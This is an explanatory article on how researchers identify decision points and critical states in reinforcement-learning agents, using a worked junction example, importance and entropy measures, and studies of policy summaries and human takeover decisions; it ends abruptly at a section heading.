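# Decision points in the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents

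## What does a policy tell us about an agent's decisions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers use it to train agents that play video games, steer robots, suggest hospital treatments or carry out tasks through a language model. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The rule is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read.

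An agent's policy produces an action at every time step, and a game agent may act thousands of times in one game. Most of those actions hardly matter. Someone who has to explain or correct the agent wants to know where it could have acted differently and where that would have made a difference. Researchers call these places decision points, meaning steps at which the choice of action counts as a decision by some stated criterion. Several criteria are in use, and a step that meets one may fail another.

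### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, often zero) and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so how the agent reached the current state makes no further difference. A run that ends, such as one game, is called an episode.

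In a small task invented as an example, an agent starts in a corridor cell, C1, and passes through a second cell, C2, to a junction, J. It has three actions in every cell: left, right and stay. In C1 and C2, left and right both advance the agent one cell. At J, left gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode, while right leads to two more cells, R1 and then R2. Left and right both advance the agent one cell there too, and leaving R2 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Stay always uses a step without moving the agent. The task is deterministic, and no other step gives a reward.

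Left pays at once and right pays more but later, so comparing them takes some way of weighing early rewards against late ones. The return does this. It is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward for the action at step t and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The reward for the present action counts in full, the next counts γ times as much, and so on. One can read γ as a survival rate, as if each step carried a probability of 1 − γ that everything stops there. Discounting also favours speed: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

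The junction task has a steeper discount of 0.9. From C1, an agent that walks straight to the prize earns a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. An agent that walks to J and turns left earns 0.9² × 4 = 3.24.

### Policies, with and without memory

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state, π(a|s), and the agent draws its action from that distribution.

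Both definitions assume that the agent can tell which state it is in, but often it can't. If its camera shows only bare walls, it gets the same picture in C1 as in C2. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places, each of which may need a different action. Such an agent has to act on more than the current picture, and it can use at most everything it has observed and done so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) defines a history-dependent decision rule similarly, as a map from the record of past states and actions to probabilities over the next action.

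For an agent with memory, "state" means the whole history, which in practice the agent carries as a compressed summary. Rerunning a moment of the agent's behaviour therefore requires restoring this memory as well as the current observation.

### What a state and an action are worth

The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s, whether or not the policy favours it, and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the expected gain or loss from taking a now instead of leaving the choice to the policy. The advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

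These quantities all belong to a particular policy. A natural one to begin with is an optimal policy, one whose state values no other policy can beat anywhere. Its values obey the Bellman optimality equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the place it leads to, and a state is worth as much as its best action. That best action is the greedy action. (For an agent still in training, it is the one that the agent currently rates highest, which may be wrong.)

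In the junction task one can solve the equations by hand, working back from the prize:

1. Leaving R2 pays 10 and ends the episode, so V(R2) = 10.
2. Advancing from R1 pays nothing and leads to R2, so V(R1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.
3. At J, right pays nothing and leads to R1, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Left is worth 4. Stay only postpones the choice by a step and so can't be the best action. That leaves V(J) = 8.1, and stay is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.
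4. Advancing from C2 leads to J, so V(C2) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.
5. Advancing from C1 leads to C2, so V(C1) = 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561.

| Cell | V | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6.561 | 6.561 | 6.561 | 5.905 |
| C2 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.561 |
| J | 8.1 | 4 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| R1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| R2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

One optimal policy is to go right in all five cells. Because the action is the same in every cell, the policy doesn't show how J differs from C1. The action values show that going left in C1 would not have reduced the expected return, while going left at J would have reduced it by 4.1, about half of the return available. J is a critical state, one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return. A routine state is one in which the actions under consideration lead to the same distribution of returns. C1 is routine if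 the analyst considers only *left* and *right*, and not *stay*.

Values and advantages depend on the policy. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at J to choose between left and right. Then V(J) drops to 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.05, and C2 is worth only 5.445, because the corridor now leads to a coin toss. The advantage of going right rises from zero under the optimal policy to 2.05, but the gap between right and left is 4.1 under both policies. A statement about how good an action was therefore needs to specify the alternative it is compared with and the policy the agent follows afterwards.

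The critical states also depend on the discount. At J, right is worth 10γ² and left is worth 4, so right is the better action only when γ is above about 0.63. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value, so stay is worth 10 at J, the same as right. Murphy shows the same effect in a strip of five cells with a reward of 1 at one end. Without discounting, every action in every cell is worth 1, even a step away from the goal, so the values don't show which way to go. The agent's designer chooses γ, and so partly determines which states are critical.

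Few real tasks can be solved by hand. When the rules of the environment are known, a standard method is value iteration, which starts from a guess (such as zero everywhere) and repeatedly applies the Bellman equations to all states. In the junction task, the first sweep picks up only rewards that are one step away, so left has the higher value at J, with 4, and it still does after the second sweep. By the third, R1 has its value of 9 and right becomes the better choice at J, with 8.1. All the values are final after the fifth sweep. Estimates read after the first or second sweep would give the wrong answer in the one cell where left and right differ, which is a reason to be careful with values from a half-trained network.

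If the environment's rules are unknown, the analyst can estimate the value of taking action a in state s by sampling. The analyst puts the agent in state s, forces action a, lets the policy choose every later action, and adds up the discounted rewards. Each such run is called a rollout, and the estimate is the average over repeated rollouts. In the junction task, a single rollout of a deterministic policy gives the exact value, but a noisy environment may require a great many.

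### Why an action is not yet a decision

In reinforcement learning, every step is called a decision. The model is a decision process, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* formally defines a policy as a sequence of decision rules, with one rule to learn for every "decision epoch". This usage is harmless for designing learning algorithms but poor for interpreting behaviour, because it yields an enormous number of decisions, and that number depends on the length of a time step.

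*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) opens its argument with an agent that acts 50 times a second instead of 10. The agent's path may be the same, but it makes five times as many "decisions". Each decision also matters less, because an action that lasts a fiftieth of a second has little time to change anything. Tallec and colleagues prove that, if the environment changes smoothly, the gap between Q(s, a) and V(s) shrinks in proportion to the time step, so that in continuous time no single action affects the return.

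Staying at J fits that pattern. A single stay loses 0.81 in the original task, but only about 0.085 if each step is cut into ten and the discount is adjusted to match. Turning left at J does not fit it, because left ends the episode and loses 4.1 however short the steps are. Such an abrupt ending falls outside the theorem's smoothness condition. A useful criterion should detect the left turn and be fairly insensitive to step length. Short steps can also make learning harder. In *Towards TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses an action afresh at every step struggles to learn when a new decision is necessary, and they let it commit to one action for several steps instead.

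In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) encountered the problem in hospital records. Their data track intensive-care patients with low blood pressure hour by hour, with four possible actions: no treatment, fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, or both treatments. The training set contains 555,196 steps from 11,739 patient records, around 47 per patient. Patients received no treatment in about 80% of the states, so asking for a recommendation at each step makes little sense.

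Zhang and colleagues keep only the states in which clinicians treated similar patients differently. A state counts as a decision point if at least two actions each have 20 or more close neighbours in the data. They then group these points into 33 clusters, few enough for a doctor to inspect one by one. They also merge consecutive steps in the same cluster, so that a decision is an action that moves the patient from one cluster to another.

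That is a clear case of separating decisions from actions, with two reservations. The policy is the clinicians', inferred from what they did, and doctors may disagree even in states where the choice of treatment matters little. The filter also excludes fewer steps than one might expect from the figure of 33, since the largest cluster alone holds 117,730 decision points, more than a fifth of all the steps.

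An analyst therefore wants a short list of steps, with the alternatives at each step and what would have followed from them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, quote a good example of such a comparison, an explanation that gives the chosen action an 85% chance of completing the task and another action 38%. Keeping the list short requires some way of leaving steps out. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that people soon forget a decision about what to have for dinner, but not one about which country to live in. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, make the same point about Tetris, where the orientation of a falling piece doesn't matter until it reaches the floor. They conclude that "when to act" deserves as much study as "how to act".

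"Decision" here is the analyst's label for a step that meets some criterion, and it implies nothing about deliberation or awareness. Jacq and colleagues introduce their work with a comparison to people, who drop their habits and concentrate when a situation demands it, but their method measures reward and control, not thought. An agent in the junction task could be a lookup table with five rows. Reading the row for J takes the same operation as reading the row for C1, but J is still a decision point if the criterion is the choice's effect on the return.

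Four criteria cover most of the work on the subject:

- By effect on return, a step is a decision if the available actions differ widely in action value, for which a common measure is the highest Q in the state minus the lowest.
- By the policy's own probabilities, a step is a decision if the policy gives more than one action a real chance, which researchers often measure by entropy, that is, by how evenly the policy spreads its probability.
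- By departure from a default, a step is a decision if the agent does something other than what a reference behaviour, such as acting at random, would have done.
- By the effect of replacing the action, a step is a decision if swapping in a different action and letting the run continue changes what happens afterwards.

Usage is looser than the list suggests. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which shares its title with the earlier survey, reviews more than 250 papers. It finds eight works that summarise a policy by its "critical states" and notes that the definition varies among them. Before applying any criterion to a logged action, one also has to know that the action reflects what the agent had learned, since agents in training also act at random to explore.

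## When does the choice of action change the expected return?

If all the actions in a state have the same value, the agent's choice does not change the expected return. Researchers measure how far a state is from that condition in several ways, each of which reduces the state's action values to a single number. An analyst can then rank thousands of steps by that number and examine the highest-ranked ones.

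### Four measures of what is at stake

The classic measure is the highest action value minus the lowest. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, call it the importance of a state:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

They credit the formula to Clouse, who used it in a 1996 thesis to estimate a learner's confidence. They were studying teaching, in which a trained agent watches a beginner and may suggest an action only a limited number of times, so it should save its advice for the states that matter. In Pac-Man, where the player collects food in a maze while ghosts give chase, importance peaks periodically because some moves lose the game or earn a lot and others are trivial. Importance varies less in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and no single move wins or loses.

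In Pac-Man, students often learned slightly faster when the teacher saved its advice for important states than when it gave all of it at the start. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and report the best, so the comparison is a little generous to the importance measure. Students did better still when the teacher also knew which action they were about to take and corrected only mistakes, so it gave no advice in important states where they already acted correctly.

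The action gap is the best action value minus the second best. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) defined it for tasks with two actions, where it equals Torrey and Taylor's importance. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses it for any number of actions. Both papers are about how accurate an agent's estimates have to be. If every estimate in a state is off by less than half the gap, the greedy action is still the right one. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose wrongly but loses little by it.

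Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the mean instead:

max over a of Q(s, a) − mean over a of Q(s, a)

The mean value of the actions is the return an agent would expect if it picked one at random, so the difference between the best action's value and the mean is the expected return lost by acting at random for one step. A state is critical if that loss exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues wanted to show people how a robot behaves in critical states, and found in user studies that this helped them judge when to take control.

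Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of Q over the actions and derive it from a more basic idea. Suppose the agent picks its action in s at random, with equal probabilities, and follows its policy afterwards. The return G then has some variance. Once the action is known, the variance that remains comes from luck and from later random choices. Karino and colleagues define the importance of the state as the average reduction:

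SI(s) = Var[G | s] − E[Var(G | s, a)] = Var[Q(s, a)]

The second step uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the return into the variance between the actions' average returns and the average variance within each action. An action's average return is its Q-value, so subtracting the within-action part leaves the variance of the Q-values. The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate a whole distribution of returns.

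Karino and colleagues tried the measure on a maze of 121 cells, with cliffs all along the middle column except for one opening. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. The opening scored highest. Two of its four actions are fatal, compared with one of four in a cell beside a cliff. If later rewards are barely discounted, the gap in expected return between the best and worst actions is about the same in both places, but the variance across actions is about a third larger in the opening.

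They then made a learning agent take its greedy action 95% of the time in critical states and explore as before elsewhere, keeping the overall amount of exploration roughly the same. The median number of steps it needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. This is decent indirect evidence that the measure identifies states where a wrong action does harm. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the critical states were those where the paddle would miss the ball unless it moved. A moment later, when the paddle was certain to hit the ball whatever the agent did, the state no longer counted as critical, so the choice that affects the return can come before the paddle touches the ball.

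Huang and colleagues and Karino and colleagues both worked with the top 10% of states. Such a cut-off always labels some states as critical, even in a task where very little depends on any action.

### The measures in the junction task

The action values in the junction task give these scores, with equal weight on *left*, *right* and *stay* for the mean and the variance:

| Cell | Best − worst | Action gap | Best − mean | Variance |
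|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| C2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| J | 4.1 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 3.14 |
| R1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| R2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

All four measures rank J first. Three of them also rise steadily along the corridor, although the agent has the same choice between moving on and wasting a step in C1, C2, R1 and R2. Wasting a step reduces the expected return by a tenth of the state's value, and that value grows as the agent nears the prize. Best minus worst is 1.5 times as large in R2 as in C1 only because of this growth. An analyst who sets a low threshold will therefore include routine steps just before a reward.

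The action gap avoids this, because *left* and *right* tie for best everywhere except at J. But the second-best action at J is *stay*, so the gap there, 0.81, is the return lost by waiting one step, not the difference between the two roads. It would still be 0.81 if the reward for turning left were 0 or −100.

The scores also depend on which actions the designer provides. If the agent gets a fourth action, *quit*, which ends the episode with a penalty of 10 in any cell, best minus worst becomes 16.6 in C1, 17.3 in C2, 18.1 at J, 19 in R1 and 20 in R2, so the junction drops to third place. By variance it is fourth. Best minus mean still ranks it first, but narrowly, with 5.75 against 5.25 for R2. The action gap doesn't change, but it is sensitive to duplicate actions. If the designer adds a second action that does the same as *right*, the action gap at J falls to zero, even though turning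 left still lowers the expected return by as much as before.

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) use the difference in expected return between the best and worst actions. They acknowledge that this measure may make little sense when a state offers many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

### Two roads of equal value

A junction whose two roads are equally good is a harder case for all these measures. Suppose *left* at J yields 8.1 instead of 4, which equals the value of going right, and nothing else changes. The worst action at J is now *stay*, at 7.29, so best minus worst drops from 4.1 to 0.81, between 0.73 in C2 and 0.9 in R1. The action gap is zero. Best minus mean is 0.27 and the variance is 0.15, both also between the scores of the neighbouring cells.

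By these numbers, J is no different from a corridor cell. But an agent that turns left there stops with 8.1, while one that turns right goes through two more cells to collect 10. The choice at J explains why the agent ends up at one prize and not the other.

So the measures detect stakes, meaning how much expected return depends on the action, and they can miss a choice between different outcomes of equal value. Whether that is a fault depends on the analyst's purpose. Amir and Amir give the example of a car in a city, where missing a turn matters little if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a motorway exit may cause a long delay. Ranking the exit above the turn makes sense for a passenger who wants to know whether the car is competent, but is less useful to a resident who wants to know why the car keeps coming down the same street.

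Two actions with the same expected return may also involve a trade-off. If a designer adds rewards for speed and safety into one number, a faster action and a safer one can have the same total. Milani and colleagues describe reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named parts and computes a separate Q-value for each. These Q-values may differ between the two actions even when the totals do not. The technique only helps if the reward includes the difference that interests the analyst.

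Two actions can also tie in expected return but differ in risk. Suppose that leaving R2 gives a reward of either 20 or 0, with equal probability. Going right from J is still worth 8.1 on average, but the return is either 16.2 or 0, while going left always returns 8.1. None of the four scores changes. For the variance, this is because Karino and colleagues' derivation subtracts the uncertainty in the return that remains once the action is known.

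*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines a state as routine under a policy if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of the episode's return, and as critical otherwise. A state can therefore be critical even if all of those actions have the same average return. The definition has to use whole distributions because the training methods studied in the paper convert a run's final return into a score and apply that score to every step. This conversion is generally nonlinear, so two actions with the same average return can receive different average scores.

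Whether a junction is routine or critical can depend on how the analyst treats delay. At the even fork with certain prizes, the discounted return is 8.1 on both roads, so comparing discounted returns still fails to identify J as critical. Pernot and Retault's model has a single reward at the end and no discount, so the returns are 8.1 and 10, and J is critical.

### Which alternatives count?

Pernot and Retault compare only the actions that the policy might take, meaning those with a probability above zero. A policy that is certain to brake at a cliff edge has only one such action there, so there is nothing to compare it with and the state is routine. J is routine for the same reason under the policy that always goes right, even in the original task, where turning left would halve the return.

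Huang and colleagues' clearest example of a critical state is one in which the car ahead of a self-driving car slams on its brakes. The self-driving car must slow down at once, and a good policy will brake with near certainty. The state is still critical because braking has a much higher expected return than the average action. The opening between the cliffs in Karino and colleagues' maze likewise keeps its high score after the agent has learned to walk straight through.

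The two definitions serve different purposes. Pernot and Retault want to know which steps the policy can learn from, and they prove that routine steps contribute nothing, on average, to its updates. The agent can't learn from an action it never takes. But someone deciding whether to let the car drive wants to know what would happen if it failed to brake, so they need to examine the actions it never takes.

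Karino and colleagues' formula takes the variance over a distribution of actions, so that distribution has to be chosen explicitly. They gave every action equal probability so that all actions would count. With the policy's own probabilities instead, J's score is zero under a policy that always goes right. If the policy goes right 99% of the time and left 1%, the score is 0.17, compared with 3.14 under equal weights. An analyst can report both the policy-weighted score, which accounts for how likely the agent is to take each action, and the equal-weight score, which treats all available actions alike.

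Other baselines lie in between. Milani and colleagues describe VIPER, a method that approximates a policy with decision trees and concentrates on states where V(s), the value under the policy, is far above the worst Q-value. For an optimal policy, this difference equals the best Q-value minus the worst. For an agent that chooses between left and right at J by coin toss, the difference is 2.05 instead of 4.1, because V(s) is then the average of the two Q-values. Jacq and colleagues' lazy-gap uses a default behaviour as the baseline.

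Pernot and Retault's definition also draws a very sharp boundary. Many neural-network policies give every action at least a tiny probability, and a chance of one in a million is enough to include an action in the comparison. The cliff edge then becomes critical, but so does every corridor cell in the junction task, because *stay* delays the prize and lowers the discounted return. Pernot and Retault say that exact equality is an idealisation and that real states lie on a spectrum. They suggest putting a threshold on the distance between the return distributions, but do not develop the theory of that version.

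Their illustration of the idea is easier to apply than the definition. A coding agent that has decided to inspect some failing tests may run the whole suite, run one test or read a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug hardly changes. Deciding which part of the program contains the bug changes it a good deal. (They call the proportion of critical steps in a run the decision density.)

### Wrong values and later mistakes

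All of this assumes that the action values are correct. In practice, a network usually learns them along with the policy, and good behaviour is weak evidence that they are accurate, because an agent only has to rank the best action highest to act well. Farahmand studied why agents often perform almost perfectly while their estimated values are still far off. In a chain of 500 states, the loss in performance shrank nearly twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the error in the values.

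Errors in an agent's value estimates can change an importance score without changing what the agent does. If an agent in the junction task estimated *left* at 6 instead of 4, with the other values correct, it would still go right every time, but best minus worst at J would be 2.1, about half the true figure. Best minus worst always depends on the estimate for a bad action, and these estimates are especially suspect because a well-trained agent seldom takes bad actions and so gets little experience of what follows.

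Estimation errors can also make an unimportant state look important. If three actions have the same true value and the network estimates each with a little noise, the highest estimate will be above the lowest, so the score is positive. Long runs of routine steps give many chances for this error. In training, Pernot and Retault find that judging each step by its own estimated advantage is most valuable when critical steps are rare, but the benefit stops growing once the variance of the estimation error exceeds the proportion of critical steps. One safeguard against falsely high scores is to check the highest-ranked states with rollouts of each action.

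Even perfect values describe one action followed by a particular policy. Suppose the agent in the original task goes right at J and moves on correctly from R2, but a fault makes it stay in R1 for ever. Under this policy it never reaches the prize from the start, so C1, C2, J and R1 all have a value of zero. In C1 and C2 no single change of action helps, so best minus worst is zero. At J it is 4, because turning left would bring in the small reward. R1 is a corridor cell, but the agent's fault there makes it the most critical state in the task, with a score of 9.

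That is the right answer for someone who wants to repair the agent, but it is misleading for someone studying the task, who would be better served by the optimal policy's values. At J, left is the best action by the faulty policy's own values, even though right is better once the fault in R1 is fixed.

Repeated mistakes cause a related problem, which Bellemare and colleagues illustrate with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but carries a 50% risk of moving the agent to a bad state permanently. They set the numbers so that abstaining is worth 0 and eating is worth −ε, for some small positive ε, so the action gap is only ε. But −ε is the value of eating once and then abstaining forever. An agent that eats whenever it can has an expected return of −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is about −1.8ε at a discount factor γ of 0.9.

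The factor is modest in that example because the bad state soon ends the habit. In the junction task, staying in C1 once lowers the return by 0.66, a tenth of the total available, and staying there forever loses all of it. No single stay would look like a serious error in a list ranked by importance.

Bellemare and colleagues propose computing the values as if the agent repeats any action that leaves it in the same state. In the junction task this makes *stay* worth zero in every cell, since an agent that keeps staying earns nothing. The second-best action at J is then *left*, and the action gap becomes 4.1 at J and zero everywhere else, as one would want from a junction detector. Best minus worst becomes less useful, rising to 8.1 at J and 10 in R2, because the worst action in every cell now earns nothing.

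The new calculation was meant to improve learning. In one test, the agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. It acted 100 times a second, and a successful ride took 50,000 steps or more. Each step contributed so little to the return that small errors in the estimated values could reverse the ranking of the actions. With the standard calculation, early policies circled the goal forever, while the new one soon produced policies that reached it.

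### Showing people the important states

HIGHLIGHTS is the best-known use of best minus worst to explain agents. Amir and Amir wanted to give people a short video summary of an agent, since watching it play at length takes time and most of what it does is uninteresting. Their program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and computes the importance of each state from the agent's Q-values. It keeps the five highest-scoring states, with a minimum spacing between them, and shows each in a clip of 40 states, ten of them after the important one.

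The most important moments in a game may all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces it only if the new state scores higher. Less important but different situations can then stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose which agent they would want to play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries, made of either the first clips from the agent's play or random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

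The comparison with random clips is more informative, and there the advantage was significant for only one pair of agents, those trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. The first clips were misleading when comparing the weakest and strongest agents, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

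A second experiment, with 48 participants, gave stronger results. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents. In both experiments, participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the second, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

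These results support the usefulness of the summaries, but they are only indirect evidence about decision points. The participants judged overall skill from clips of 40 states, and many explained their choice by events they had seen, such as Pac-Man eating a ghost or getting caught. A clip can be informative because it shows a dramatic event, whether or not the agent had a real choice just before it. A weak agent's Q-values may also be too poor to identify the states that a person would consider important. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

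Later work has found the measure less suited to some tasks, such as comparing agents. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, argue that existing summary methods are of limited help for this, and summarise the disagreements between two policies instead. If two agents act identically wherever the stakes are high and differ elsewhere, separate lists of their important states could look much the same.

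*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole runs by their average importance per step. It compares best minus worst with versions that multiply it by another quantity, such as closeness to the goal, measured by the state's value relative to that of the final state. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest by best minus worst all reached the 1,000-step limit and earned 117 points on average. With the closeness factor, the top five averaged 319 steps and 207 points. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the difference was slight, at 70.0 steps against 68.8.

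F and colleagues then took the top run from each ranking, forbade the original action at each state in turn, and let the policy continue from there. Some of the altered runs did better than the run ranked first by best minus worst, but none did better than the run ranked first with the closeness factor.

The comparison shows that a run full of important states need not be a good run. This follows from the definition of importance, because a lander that hovers close to disaster for 1,000 steps has a great deal at stake throughout. The comparison doesn't show that the closeness factor finds decisions better, because multiplying by the state's value favours successful runs almost automatically. The altered runs give more direct evidence. At several places in the run ranked first by best minus worst, a different action led to a better result, so the agent had an alternative worth taking.

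## Does confidence or hesitation mark a decision?

To measure the stakes in a state, an analyst needs action values, and these may be missing or wrong. The policy's probabilities are easier to come by, since the agent uses them to choose every action. In some states the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, and in others it divides it among several. Policy entropy measures how even the division is:

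H(s) = −Σ over a of π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all n actions are equally likely. The maximum is ln n, which is 0.69 nats for two actions and 1.10 for three. A policy that goes right 99% of the time and left 1% has an entropy of 0.06 nats.

Researchers interpret entropy in opposite ways. Some who study robots and games look for decision points where entropy is low, reasoning that an agent commits to one action when the others would lead to much worse results. Many who study language models look where entropy is high, because the text could continue in several ways from there. They disagree largely because training makes the two kinds of agent random in different ways.

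### Low entropy as a sign of high stakes

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a finished policy no reason to stay random. In the junction task, the policy that always goes right has zero entropy in every cell. Huang and colleagues point out that such a policy seems to treat every state as critical. They therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises

E[Σ over t of γ^t (r_t + α H(s_t))]

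The temperature α (alpha) sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. Designers often add an entropy bonus to make an agent explore, but it also leaves the trained policy random where acting randomly loses little reward.

The exact form follows from a short calculation. In a single state with fixed action values, the policy has to maximise

Σ over a of π(a) Q(a) − α Σ over a of π(a) ln π(a)

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − α ln π(a) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

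π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ over b of exp(Q(s, b)/α)

Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), so the ratio between two actions' probabilities depends only on the gap between their Q values. An action that is worse by α is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that is worse by 4α is about 55 times less likely.

With the optimal action values of the junction task and α = 1, this formula gives *right* a probability of 68% at J, *stay* 30% and *left* 1%, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. In C2, *left* and *right* get 40% each and *stay* gets 19%, so the entropy is 1.05 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.

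| Cell | Entropy at α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| C2 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| J | 0.003 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| R1 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| R2 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

J has the lowest entropy at all three temperatures, but an entropy value means little unless we know the temperature α. At α = 10, the entropies of J and the corridor are so close that a small error in the network could hide the difference.

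A real maximum-entropy agent also values the bonuses it will collect later, which the table leaves out. With α = 1, it stays in C2 about 35% of the time, slightly more often than it goes left, because waiting lowers the task return only slightly and earns another bonus. Its entropy is still higher in C2 (1.10) than at J (0.66).

Under one of Huang and colleagues' definitions, a state is critical if the policy's entropy is below a threshold. This definition requires only the policy's output and works for continuous actions such as a steering angle. But they found best minus mean more reliable in practice, because a policy can receive the entropy bonus without behaving randomly. One cause they mention is action clipping. For example, a simulator might accept steering commands from −1 to 1 and replace anything outside that range with the nearest limit. A policy that needs to turn as hard as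 possible can then spread its probability over many commands beyond the limit, so its entropy is high even though the car turns equally hard every time.

### Do critical states help people decide when to step in?

Huang and colleagues ran two online studies to test whether seeing a policy's critical states helps people trust it to the right degree. The first used the game Pong and had 72 participants in six groups. Each participant judged which of six positions were critical, learned something about a policy, and then decided for each of the same positions whether to take control from the policy.

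Five of the groups each saw a set of critical states that Huang and colleagues had put together by hand, with at most one fault per set. One set was correct, and one left out a critical state. Two included a state that wasn't critical, a mild error in one set and a serious one in the other. The last set showed the policy taking the wrong action in a critical state. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

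Participants who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less than the group that saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help, all with p < 0.0001. They also took control significantly more often in one of the two critical positions and in a third position that was only weakly critical. Participants shown sets with missing or superfluous critical states did not report significantly less trust, and their tendency to take control more often was weak (p = 0.11). Good examples were only partly reassuring, since almost half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in a similar critical state still took control there.

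The driving study is closer to real use, because the critical states came from trained policies. Sixty participants judged two policies for steering a car past slower traffic. Policy A was trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, one per 700 time steps for A and one per 640 for B, but B failed in a few simple situations that A handled. Participants saw either ten critical states of each policy, a one-minute run of each, or each policy's actions in random states. Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each, to avoid showing ten near-identical scenes.

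Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations. Those who had seen critical states gave significantly higher ratings to the worse policy (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not. Those who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control in general, so the method made them more selective rather than simply raising their suspicion.

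Participants' answers about trust were less conclusive. Those who had seen critical states tended to favour policy A on all five questions, but there was only weak evidence that the type of exposure changed how much more they trusted A than B (p = 0.1), and the follow-up comparisons were not significant. They did agree significantly more with A's choice of critical states than with B's (p = 0.01). A summary statistic such as the crash rate would have been little help to them in deciding which car to watch, or when.

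Neither study tests entropy as a criterion. The Pong sets were made by hand, and the driving study used action values to identify critical states. The results support showing people critical states, but choosing states by low entropy might have produced different ones.

### High entropy as a fork in the text

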